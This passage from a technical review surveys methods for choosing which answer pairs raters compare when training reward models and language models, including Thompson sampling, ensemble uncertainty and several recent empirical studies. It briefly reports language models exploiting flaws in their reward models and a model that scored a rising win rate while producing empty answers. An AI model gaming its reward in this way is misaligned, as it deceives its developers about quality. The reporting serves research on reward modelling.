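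For the earlier options A, B and C, with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the rule would compare A with B in 37% of rounds, B with C in 37% and A with C in 26%. This is close to uniform sampling. Even a pair that splits 90 to 10 gets 36% as many comparisons as one that splits evenly. In the long run, the rule makes every pair's estimated win rate about equally precise.

The rule needs reasonable estimates of the win probabilities before it can work, so Roy and colleagues begin with uniform sampling for about 4*K*² rounds, where *K* is the number of options. This is 100 rounds for five options, but it would be 10,000 rounds for the developer's fifty answers, or about eight comparisons for every pair. The 300 choices would run out long before the adaptive part began.

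Roy and colleagues prove that the expected simple regret falls in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of comparisons, and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The proof assumes that every win probability is at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and that the errors in the estimated probabilities shrink faster than *T*^(−1/4).

This does not show that the rule is better than uniform sampling, which should reach the same rate because it also gives every pair a fixed share of the comparisons. Any advantage must be in the constants, which the proof bounds very loosely. With five options and win probabilities between 10% and 90%, one constant in the upper bound is more than 40 million.

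The method first estimates a win probability for every pair, then finds the Bradley-Terry-Luce scores that best fit the whole table. The weights in this fit do not depend on how often the rule showed each pair. Errors in the estimated probabilities will bias the scores, so Roy and colleagues correct for this by applying inverse probability weighting to the difference between the rater's actual choice and the prediction.

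Suppose the model predicts that an option has a 70% chance of winning, but its true chance is 60%, and the pair has a 20% chance of appearing in each round. A win contributes 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and a loss contributes −0.7/0.2, or −3.5. When the pair appears, the average contribution is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 3.5 = −0.5. Since the pair appears in a fifth of rounds, the average over all rounds is −0.1, which equals the true chance minus the predicted chance. The method then converts this correction into a change in the scores.

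Roy and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each of several scenarios. In most scenarios, five options followed the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. In the others, three options had win probabilities that no set of scores could reproduce. When a separate regression estimated each pair's win probability, the rule had substantially lower regret than uniform sampling in every scenario. With a single Bradley-Terry-Luce model for all pairs, the gain was smaller when there were a few types of prompt and larger when prompts varied continuously. The rule still had lower regret than uniform sampling when the model did not fit.

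The scenarios probably favored the rule, because many pairs were lopsided. In one scenario, the scores for one type of prompt are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. Uniform sampling gives 60% of its comparisons to pairs with gaps of 3 or 4, where the outcome is rarely in doubt. With accurate estimates, the new rule would give them about 20%.

In the same example, however, the rule would compare the two worst options with each other in 23% of rounds, because they are tied. It would compare the best option with each of its two closest rivals in only 18%. Roy and colleagues suggest dropping clearly inferior options in future versions. Thompson sampling already avoids most of these wasted comparisons.

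### Why double Thompson sampling lagged behind

Despite that advantage, double Thompson sampling did worse than the new rule in the scenarios with few types of prompt, when all the methods used a single Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Maximum entropy sampling and maximum informative pair selection did too, and all three were sometimes worse than uniform sampling. Every method started with the same 100 uniform rounds, so a poor start cannot explain the difference.

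Roy and colleagues suggest that rules designed to keep regret low during testing, or to find one best option regardless of the prompt, may not produce good recommendations for every type of prompt. In this test, showing bad options did no harm, and the comparisons that double Thompson sampling skips could have improved a model that shares information between pairs. The result is a reason to test double Thompson sampling before using it for final recommendations, but not a reason to abandon it where showing poor options does harm.

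It is also limited evidence about Thompson sampling in general. Roy and colleagues cite a 2024 method for problems with varying contexts as the source of their version, not Wu and Liu's algorithm. They did not include top-two Thompson sampling, which would have been a fairer comparison because Russo designed it to choose well at the end of a test. Five options in 1,000 rounds is also an easier problem than fifty answers with 300 choices, where ruling out weak options early matters more.

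### Three tests with language models

Roy and colleagues then tested their rule on three existing collections of comparisons between language models. They simulated active selection by looking up a recorded choice for each pair the rule selected. These tests compared the rule only with uniform sampling, so they provide no further evidence about Thompson sampling.

| Collection | Comparisons available | Rounds | How often the final model agreed with raters' choices |
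|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | About 4,400 | 100 | Nearly 80%, compared with slightly better than guessing for uniform sampling |
| Chatbot Arena | About 33,000 | Not stated | Substantially more often than with uniform sampling |
| LMArena-140K, five models only | 3,325 | 300 | About the same for both, and not much better than guessing |

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, with answers from six language models. The gain there is surprisingly large for a rule that changes the mix of pairs only moderately. With six models, the usual warm-up of 4*K*² would take 144 rounds, longer than the whole test, so Roy and colleagues must have used a shorter one. The result needs repeating before a developer relies on it.

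The five models in the LMArena test were those with the most comparisons, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Roy and colleagues suggest that such strong models are so evenly matched that a prompt's broad category can't predict which one people will prefer. When every pair is close to a toss-up, *p*(1 − *p*) is nearly the same for all of them, so the rule samples pairs almost uniformly.

A rule that also considered how much data each pair already had could still help in that situation. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not consider this. If two pairs are equally close but one has 100 comparisons and the other has 80, their rule shows both equally often, although the second needs more data. Chatbot Arena's rule counts earlier votes, so it would favor the second pair.

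## Estimating uncertainty when the preference model is a neural network

Counting earlier votes works when the same pairs recur, but a language model rarely writes the same answer twice, so almost every pair a developer could show has no votes. The developer instead needs to know how much the reward model has already learned about similar answers. A posterior would show this, but nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a network with billions of weights. The particle method described earlier is also impractical, because each particle would be a copy of the whole network.

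### Drawing a head instead of drawing from the posterior

The usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. Training many complete language models takes a lot of computation, so the members often share one transformer, the large network at the core of a language model. The transformer turns each answer into a list of features, and each member is a small network, called a head, that turns those features into a score. The heads should give similar scores where the data are informative and different scores where they are not.

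Suppose four heads score three answers to the same question:

| Head | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each head stands in for one draw from the posterior. To approximate Thompson sampling, the developer picks a head at random and shows the rater the answer that head scores highest, which is A three quarters of the time and B one quarter of the time.

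Osband, Wen and colleagues named this general class of networks in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the epistemic index *z*, and different values of *z* produce different plausible scores for the same answer. In an ensemble, *z* is the number that identifies the head (*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, 2021).

A small ensemble is a coarse substitute for a posterior. If an answer has a 5% chance of being the best and the developer has ten heads, each equivalent to an independent draw from the posterior, there is a 60% chance that no head ranks that answer first. Thompson sampling then cannot pick it until further training changes the heads. With 100 heads, the chance falls to 0.6%. The epinet, described in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), avoids this limit by using a single small network that takes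 a list of random numbers as its index, so it can produce an unlimited number of draws.

### Keeping the heads different

Random starting points alone may not keep the heads different. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that such an ensemble can fit its data exactly and express almost no uncertainty elsewhere. Training each head on a different random sample of the data helps only if the data themselves vary. If a system has only received rewards of zero, every sample contains only zeros, and no head will predict a higher reward. Similarly, if very short answers have lost every comparison so far, no sample includes a very short answer winning.

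Their remedy is to add a fixed random function to each head:

$$r_k(x, y) = d_k(x, y) + p_k(x, y)$$

Here *r* is the score that head *k* gives to answer *y* for prompt *x*. The prior function *p* is a small network with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only *d* so that the sum fits the raters' choices. Training teaches *d* to cancel out the random differences between the prior functions for familiar answers, but no data force it to do so for unfamiliar ones, so the heads' scores still differ there.

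A simpler option is to penalize each head for moving away from its random starting weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, combines this with a second penalty that keeps scores centered on zero. Without the second penalty, one head might score every answer 5 points higher than another, and a developer comparing raw scores would mistake this difference for uncertainty about quality.

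Prior functions can still fail to preserve uncertainty where there is no data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) fitted networks to a simple curve with data in separate clusters. An ordinary ensemble and a network with a standard type of prior function both lost their uncertainty between the clusters, while a network with a different type of prior kept it.

### What goes wrong when the heads agree too soon

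If every head underrates a good answer, every random draw contains the same error, so Thompson sampling stops showing the answer and raters never get the chance to correct the mistake. The heads score answers by their features, so they may all underrate a whole category, such as unusually short answers.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, illustrate the problem with two options whose true averages are 0.6 and 0.5. The prior means are in the wrong order, at 0.1 for the better option and 0.9 for the worse one, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Phan and colleagues compared exact Thompson sampling with a version whose draws had 0.3 times the correct standard deviation. The overconfident version mostly tested the worse option, and after 100 rounds its data still did not show which option was better.

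This happens because the better option rarely gets a first test. Once a few tests have shown that the worse option averages about 0.5, exact draws put the better option ahead about 21% of the time. The narrow draws do so only 0.4% of the time, so its first test comes after about 260 rounds on average. Draws that were 4.5 times too wide also increased regret, because they led to too many tests of the worse option, but the tests still produced enough data to identify the better one.

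Phan and colleagues also prove that Thompson sampling may never select the best option, even if its approximate posterior stays within a fixed distance of the true one in every round. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This can happen when testing the worse option gives no information about the gap between the two options.

For this kind of overconfidence, they prove that occasionally picking an option uniformly at random is enough to make average regret per round fall to zero. The probability of a random pick can also fall toward zero, as long as the expected number of random picks grows without limit. A probability of 1/*t* in round *t* meets this condition and adds only about ten random picks in 10,000 rounds. Random picks do not solve the opposite problem, in which the approximation keeps giving a bad option too much probability.

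Low regret over long runs requires an approximation that improves as the data grow. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the error in the posterior shrinks in proportion to *n*^−α, where *n* is the number of tests. Regret over *T* rounds then grows at least as fast as *T*^(1−α), so the error has to shrink about as fast as 1/*n* for regret to stay logarithmic. Ten heads cannot achieve this, because they can represent probabilities only in steps of 10%. These are worst-case results for options tested one at a time, and they do not show how often reward models fail in this way.

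### Tests of reward-model uncertainty

Heads on a shared network can disagree widely. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads on a frozen version of Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Each head had only about 2,000 trainable weights, yet both the scores and the gaps between scores varied substantially across heads.

Disagreement is useful for choosing pairs only if it is larger where the model is more likely to be wrong, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving built an ensemble by fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model, each on a random half of the data. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that they found the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and attributes this to heads sharing a backbone.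 But Gleave and Irving trained every layer of each copy separately, so using separate networks is not a reliable fix.

Ensemble members can also all make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined five flaws that language models learned to exploit in their reward models. Ensembles did not prevent any of the five, because all the members gave higher scores to the flawed answers. Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions but underestimate it for answers unlike the training data. Those are often the answers a developer would most want raters to compare.

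*RewardUQ* provides a broader test. It compares four methods:

- an ensemble of small heads
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small trainable additions to the network's layers
- dropout, which produces varied predictions by switching off random parts of the network
- a Bayesian linear head, which approximates the posterior for the final layer's weights with a normal distribution

The researchers trained these methods on three preference datasets, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. No method was best in every case. The two methods that keep the transformer frozen improved greatly when they started from a model already trained to predict preferences. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which they attribute to overconfidence. They measured accuracy and calibration on a fixed benchmark, so the results do not show which method would select the most useful comparisons.

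### The first large demonstration

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such imperfect uncertainty estimates are good enough to save raters' time. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google, wrote 100 candidate answers. A selection rule picked two, and a simulated rater chose between them. The reward model was an ensemble of ten heads on Gemini Nano's frozen features, with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. It was updated after every 32 choices.

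They compared four selection rules:

| Rule | Answers shown to the rater |
|---|---|
| Passive | Two at random |
| Boltzmann | Two at random, favoring answers with high predicted scores |
| Infomax | The pair whose predicted outcome varies most between heads |
| Double Thompson sampling | The top answers under two randomly drawn heads |

The Boltzmann rule used a single reward model with no measure of uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling redrew the second head until it found one that ranked a different answer first. After 30 failed attempts, it picked the second answer at random. It therefore never paired an answer with itself, which makes it closer to the leader-and-challenger version of Russo's rule than to Wu and Liu's algorithm. The random fallback also means that another answer is still shown when all ten heads agree on the best one.

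Dwaracherla and colleagues measured progress by having the reward model pick the best of 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts. The simulated rater then compared each pick with a single ordinary answer from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling performed best. With about 3,000 choices, it matched the performance of passive selection after 30,000, and the percentage reduction in choices seemed to grow with the amount of data.

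Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. The four-head example suggests why. The variance in the predicted outcome is 0.044 for B against C, but only 0.028 for A against B. Infomax would therefore compare B with C, even though no head ranks C first. Double Thompson sampling would always compare A with B, the only answers that any head ranks first.

One prompt shows how uncertainty can help a reward model recover from a mistake. The simulated rater preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time. The model trained with double Thompson sampling sometimes predicted that the preferred answer would usually lose, but its margin of error always included the opposite result, and its prediction eventually became correct. The prediction of the model trained with the Boltzmann rule stayed wrong. Dwaracherla and colleagues chose this prompt to explain their results, so it is only a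 single illustration.

The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a much larger language model than Gemini Nano, and trained on human preferences. It drew its choices from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and made the same choice twice only 62% of the time on average, about what one would expect if the preferred answer won three times in four. Its choices were therefore quite noisy, but they still followed the model that the developer assumed. The experiment also left Gemini Nano unchanged, so the final answers could be no better than the best of the 100 it generated.

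### Thompson sampling while the language model learns

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit with a method called SEA. SEA uses raters' choices to update the heads and to train the language model directly, with DPO or a similar method. The improved language model then generates the next candidates.

SEA picks the first answer by Thompson sampling, using a randomly drawn head. If the raters are live users who should see good answers, it draws another head to pick the second. If they are paid annotators, the second is the answer whose comparison with the first has the largest variance in predicted outcome.

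A test of these rules supports the distinction. The two-draw version showed the best answers during training, but the annotator version produced the better final language model. A third rule, which picked both answers purely for their uncertainty, showed the worst answers during training and came between the other two on final quality. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing two similarly good answers gives the language model a weaker training signal.

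On a summarization task with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, SEA needed a fifth to a half as many choices as a method that updated just as often but used random pairs. Better selection accounts for only part of this saving, because SEA also trains the language model on extra comparisons that the heads label, which improved performance further.

The main experiments used a simulated rater that always picked the answer with the higher score. When the OpenAI language model GPT-4o mini replaced it, SEA still did best, but two rival methods changed places. One that had matched or beaten random pairs fell behind them, while the other moved ahead. Results from one simulated rater may therefore not carry over to another, let alone to people.

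### A tenfold saving at larger scale

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) combined continual training with a much larger ensemble. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and collected choices on up to 200,000 varied prompts, including writing, coding and mathematics. For each prompt, the current language model wrote 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs.

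Their reward model has one main head and an ensemble of 100 others. Each ensemble member is the sum of a fixed random prior network and a trained network, as in the formula above. All 100 members predict the outcome of each possible pair, and the rater sees the pair with the largest variance in those predictions. These additions increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

The ensemble's only job is to choose pairs. The main head provides the signal that trains the language model. If it predicts that an answer would beat another with probability *p*, training makes that answer more likely in proportion to

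$$p - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$$

An answer becomes more likely if it is expected to win and less likely if it is expected to lose. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge," to every signal. Without it, the language model improved for a while and then collapsed.

In one of their examples of the selection rule, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first two would teach the model almost nothing about which verdict people prefer. If 12 of the 16 answers were "positive" and the other four "neutral," both answers in a random pair would give the same verdict 60% of the time.

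The heads in this example had not yet been trained on any choices. Their disagreement came from their random weights alone, so at this stage the rule was only picking answers with different features. Some of its benefit may therefore come from avoiding near-identical answers, which a developer could also do without an ensemble.

### Separating better selection from faster updates

Asghari and colleagues compared four versions of training:

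| Version | When the language model updates | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all choices are in | Two random answers from the original model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices | Two random answers from the latest version |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two of 16 current answers, at random |
| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The two of 16 current answers with the largest variance |

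The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both online updating and better selection. In the offline version, raters compare answers from the original model, even though the trained model will write different ones. The online version removes this mismatch and did much better than offline training with random pairs.

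The effect of selection is the remaining gap between the random-pair and chosen-pair curves. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review from The Weekly Salt, reports that online training with random pairs helped but did not close the gap. Selection therefore added something beyond frequent updates, but by itself it saved less than the headline figure. In some other experiments, by contrast, random pairs have done about as well as chosen ones.

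The comparison between the last two versions is fairly clean. The information-directed version has a more complex main head, but Asghari and colleagues report that this change did not help the other versions. The language model also trains directly on the pairs the rater saw, so selection may help by giving it more varied examples as well as by improving the reward model. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

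A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preferences made every choice in place of human raters, again according to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It also judged the final answers. If the language model learned to exploit a quirk of this simulated rater, its measured win rate would rise even if people liked the answers less. Independent replication will also be difficult, because the prompts are internal to Google and the researchers deliberately left out some of the details needed to reproduce the results.

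### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices with their method would match one billion with offline training. They base this thousandfold saving on a curve fitted to each version's win rate after *n* choices:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The fitted number *b* determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, each with one choice. The projection therefore extends the curve for the new method to five times as many choices and the curve for offline training to 5,000 times as many.

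Small errors in *b* have a large effect when extrapolating this far. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to a thousandfold at one million, *b* must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at one million choices would be about 230-fold.

The formula also assumes that every version's win rate approaches 100% as data accumulate. Offline training might level off earlier, because raters see only answers from the original model. In that case, no number of offline choices would match the new method, and the ratio would be meaningless. The tenfold saving was measured with one simulated rater, whereas the thousandfold saving is a forecast that depends on the shape of the curves.

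### From Thompson sampling to an information rule

Asghari, Dwaracherla and Van Roy worked on both the 2024 and 2026 studies, but they changed the selection rule. The 2026 rule picks the pair with the largest variance in predicted outcome, which is essentially the infomax rule that performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. The four versions compared in 2026 do not include double Thompson sampling, so the change is not evidence that the newer rule works better than double Thompson sampling.

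One possible reason for the change is that the language model was fixed in 2024 but improved during training in 2026. The fixed model kept producing poor answers, and infomax could waste choices on them. The 2026 model probably produced fewer poor answers as it learned. The larger ensemble and its prior functions may also have made the variance a better guide to what the ensemble had yet to learn.

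In SEA, when the language model was also learning, choosing the first answer by Thompson sampling and the second for the information it would provide gave the best final quality. Testing this mixed rule against the 2026 rule, with the same ensemble and language model, would show whether Thompson sampling still helps once the language model is improving too.

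## Does active selection beat random pairs for training language models?

Selecting pairs at random takes almost no work. An active rule needs extra answers, an uncertainty estimate and more computing, so it has to save enough human choices to justify the additional work.

Early results were discouraging. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human choices between short clips of behavior. They showed raters the pairs whose predicted outcomes varied most across an ensemble of reward models. This made performance worse in some tasks, and they called the rule a "crude approximation" to picking the most valuable comparison. Gleave and Irving later used expected information gain to select data for language reward models and found no benefit over random selection.

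In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) blame part of that failure on redundancy. Developers send pairs to raters in large batches because retraining after every choice is too slow. The pairs with the highest expected information gain often resemble each other, so the later ones in a batch add little to what the model learns from the earlier ones.

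Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for variety:

$$\text{score}(x, y_1, y_2) = \text{gain}(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, H(X \cup \{x\})$$

Here *X* is the set of prompts already chosen, and *H* measures how widely they are spread among the language model's features. After each pick, the method updates *H* but not the information gain, because updating the information gain would require retraining. A prompt close to one already in the batch therefore gets a smaller bonus.

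Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had already judged, revealing each recorded choice only when the selection rule picked that pair. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict choices on new Reddit posts equally well. For news articles, which the model had not trained on, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer.

The gain in prediction is smaller than those percentages suggest. On the Reddit test, the average log-likelihoods lie mostly between −0.63 and −0.61, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the models typically gave the recorded choice a probability of 53% or 54%. The test also measured only the preference model, not a language model trained with it.

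### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on both kinds of model. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight language models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, wrote one answer each. Thirty answers make 435 pairs, and each active rule picked one pair per prompt.

Another language model, Qwen 3 235B, replaced the human rater. It scored both answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average won. After every 64 prompts, an ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model learned from these results and guided the next selections.

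The researchers then used each finished dataset in two ways. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general answer quality. Separately, they trained a new reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models recognize better answers. The table shows the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2:

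| Selection rule | Judge's score, preferred answer | Judge's score, rejected answer | Gain on the four benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Reverse double Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

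Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as meaningful if it is at least 0.008 on the four benchmarks, which test the language model, or 0.02 on RewardBench 2, which tests the reward model. By that standard, double Thompson sampling was worse than random pairs on both tests. InfoMax was worse on the four benchmarks and about equal on RewardBench 2, where its lead of 0.019 was just below the threshold. Reverse double Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB beat random pairs on both tests. They were about equal to each other on the four benchmarks, and DeltaUCB was better on RewardBench 2.

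All four active rules start by giving each answer a range of plausible scores, from a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation below its average to the same multiple above. Double Thompson sampling works as before, except that it draws each answer's score from that answer's range instead of picking a head. Reverse double Thompson sampling picks its first answer the same way. For the second, it draws new scores and picks the answer with the *lowest* one, so it pairs a likely best answer with a likely worst one. Because the draws are random, an answer with an uncertain score can be picked for either role.

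DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one answer's range and the bottom of the other's, without any random draws. InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability has the widest range.

In the four-head example from the previous section, double Thompson sampling compared A with B, and InfoMax compared B with C, which has by far the lowest average score. With ranges of one standard deviation either way, reverse double Thompson sampling would compare A with C about 96% of the time and B with C otherwise, and DeltaUCB would always compare A with C.

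### Why two strong answers make weak training data

Double Thompson sampling found good answers, as Wu and Liu designed it to do. Its preferred answers averaged 4.86 out of 5, but its rejected answers averaged 4.58. Because DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, much of the training taught the language model to avoid answers that were nearly as good as the preferred ones.

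A rater's inconsistency makes close pairs weaker still. At the start of DPO training, every choice pushes the language model toward the winner and away from the loser with the same weight. If the better answer wins with probability *p*, a share *p* of these pushes goes the right way and 1 − *p* goes the wrong way, which leaves a net push of 2*p* − 1. The table compares this with the information that a choice gives about the score gap:

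| Chance that the better answer wins | Information about the gap, *p*(1 − *p*) | Net push in DPO, 2*p* − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A rule that looks for informative comparisons and a rule that looks for good DPO training data will therefore often want opposite pairs.

This calculation assumes that raters' choices vary randomly as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model describes. Qwen's scores involved no random sampling, so inconsistency cannot explain the results here. The small differences in its scores for strong answers more likely reflect wording or Qwen's own quirks, so training on them probably helps the language model little on new prompts. On another benchmark, Qwen agreed with people's judgments only 62.7% of the time.

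InfoMax often chose small, older models because their answers were erratic and hard to predict. Even the preferred answers in its pairs scored only 3.67 on average, so the language model learned to imitate mediocre answers.

Results from two simpler rules support the idea that the gap in quality matters most for DPO. One had the judge score all 30 answers and paired the best with the worst. It gained 0.111 on the four benchmarks, less than reverse double Thompson sampling, although the judge scored 15 times as many answers. The other used no judge and always paired an answer from Qwen 3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, treating the larger model's answer as the winner. It gained 0.137, the most of any rule.

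A developer fine-tuning with DPO on common tasks might therefore get most of the benefit without paying raters. But a reward model trained on the same data performed poorly, gaining only 0.100 on RewardBench 2. It had probably learned to tell two Qwen models' answers apart, which helps little in judging answers from other sources.

### How far the gains extend

Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by reverse double Thompson sampling or DeltaUCB produced a better language model than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full original dataset.

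Melikidze and colleagues also ran both new rules five times. The average gains on the four benchmarks were 0.114 for reverse double Thompson sampling and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the 0.046 for random pairs. On RewardBench 2 they were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 for random pairs.

DeltaUCB's original 0.339 is about five standard deviations above its repeat average, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers had tried 12 ensemble settings for each active rule and chosen the best separately for each test, so the repeats may have used settings that suit DPO. Random selection has no ensemble to tune. On three other collections of prompts, DeltaUCB's reward models beat random selection's by 0.023 to 0.039. It may therefore have a small advantage for reward models, but the evidence is much weaker than for fine-tuning.

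The advantage in fine-tuning also depends on the training method. Reverse double Thompson sampling beat random pairs by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with an alternative called IPO and 0.015 with another called SimPO. The SimPO gain is no larger than the standard deviation between SimPO runs.

The gain from reverse double Thompson sampling depended on which language models supplied the answers. It was 0.112 with all 30 models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and only 0.017 with the 15 largest. Without weak answers in the pool, there were few large gaps in quality to find. A developer whose fifty answers all come from one strong model is probably closer to the last case.

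### Random pairs from a model's own answers

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that wrote all the candidate answers itself and kept updating as labels arrived. The active rule first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable. Among those, it chose the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, a score that DPO derives from how much more likely an answer has become since training began.

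They trained four language models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges, in various combinations. The main measure was how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 and the active rule in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation across the three runs. With the full GPT-5 as judge, random pairs produced a win rate of 54.7% and the active rule 49.0%, no improvement over the starting model. The active rule also took about 20 times as long per cycle of selection and training, 181 seconds instead of 9.

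Models sometimes had high win rates despite serious damage. In one run with a reward model as judge, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model ended up producing only empty answers, while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested the models' general ability on seven standard benchmarks.

On this measure, the active rule had one clear benefit. When Gemma learned harmlessness from two of the reward models, random pairs lowered its accuracy by an average of 10 and 12 percentage points, while the active rule left it almost unchanged. Those average drops are consistent with one run in three collapsing and the others keeping their accuracy. But on the instruction-following task, accuracy fell by an average of more than 9 points with the active rule in three combinations, including one where random pairs caused no drop. With only three runs per combination, it is hard to say how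 much the active rule reduces the risk of a collapse.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model's own answers are already varied enough that active selection can add little. Their results support this for one active rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They did not test Thompson sampling or any rule that uses an ensemble.

### Two methods that did better than random pairs

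Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, also chose among the current model's own answers but got a more favorable result. In each round, the model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs, and the rule chose 50 of them for labeling. It picked the pair with the largest value of

$$\left\lVert \nabla r(x, y_1) - \nabla r(x, y_2) \right\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

The gradient ∇*r* measures how much each of the language model's trainable weights affects an answer's implicit reward. The matrix *V* adds up the gradient differences of the pairs already chosen, so a pair scores highly if it would change the model in a new direction. This is the earlier shortcut for G-optimal design, with gradients in place of features. The method updates *V* after every pick, which keeps near-duplicate pairs out of the same batch. It also compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers, because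 the full gradients would be too large to store.

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with three models of 2 billion to 7 billion parameters on summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. Training on the pairs it chose generally produced answers with higher average rewards than training on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two earlier active methods. In one of the six combinations of model and task, summarization with Llama-2-7B, it scored about the same as the others. The researchers note that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models.

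The active rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* follows one of the earlier methods, by William Muldrew and colleagues. In Lin and colleagues' tests, that method did well on Gemma but worse than random pairs on Llama-2. The method was therefore unreliable in both studies, but a better rule may still help when all the answers come from one model.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, save labels in another way, by deciding which prompts need a rater at all. The current model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each of 20 reward heads votes for its favorite. If *v* is the share of votes for an answer, the disagreement is

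$$\text{vote entropy} = -\sum_j v_j \ln v_j$$

This measure of disagreement is zero when all the heads agree and 0.56 when three quarters choose one answer and a quarter choose another. In each batch, AERO finds the cutoff that best separates high-disagreement prompts from low-disagreement ones. It sends the high-disagreement prompts to the rater, choosing each pair with SEA's mix of Thompson sampling and uncertainty. For each remaining prompt, the ensemble picks the pair it is most confident about and labels it.

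The reward heads train only on the rater's choices, so they don't learn from their own mistaken labels. The language model trains on both kinds of label. AERO also leaves out pairs that the typical head predicts are close to a toss-up.

Over three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used about 82,000 labels from the simulated rater, compared with 136,000 for SEA and 192,000 for ordinary online DPO with random pairs. AERO used about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO. With the same number of labels, AERO had the highest win rate through most of training on both of the smaller models tested.

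AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, gave a less even picture. The scores below are win rates adjusted for answer length, and the first and last rows average three runs for AERO and SEA:

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
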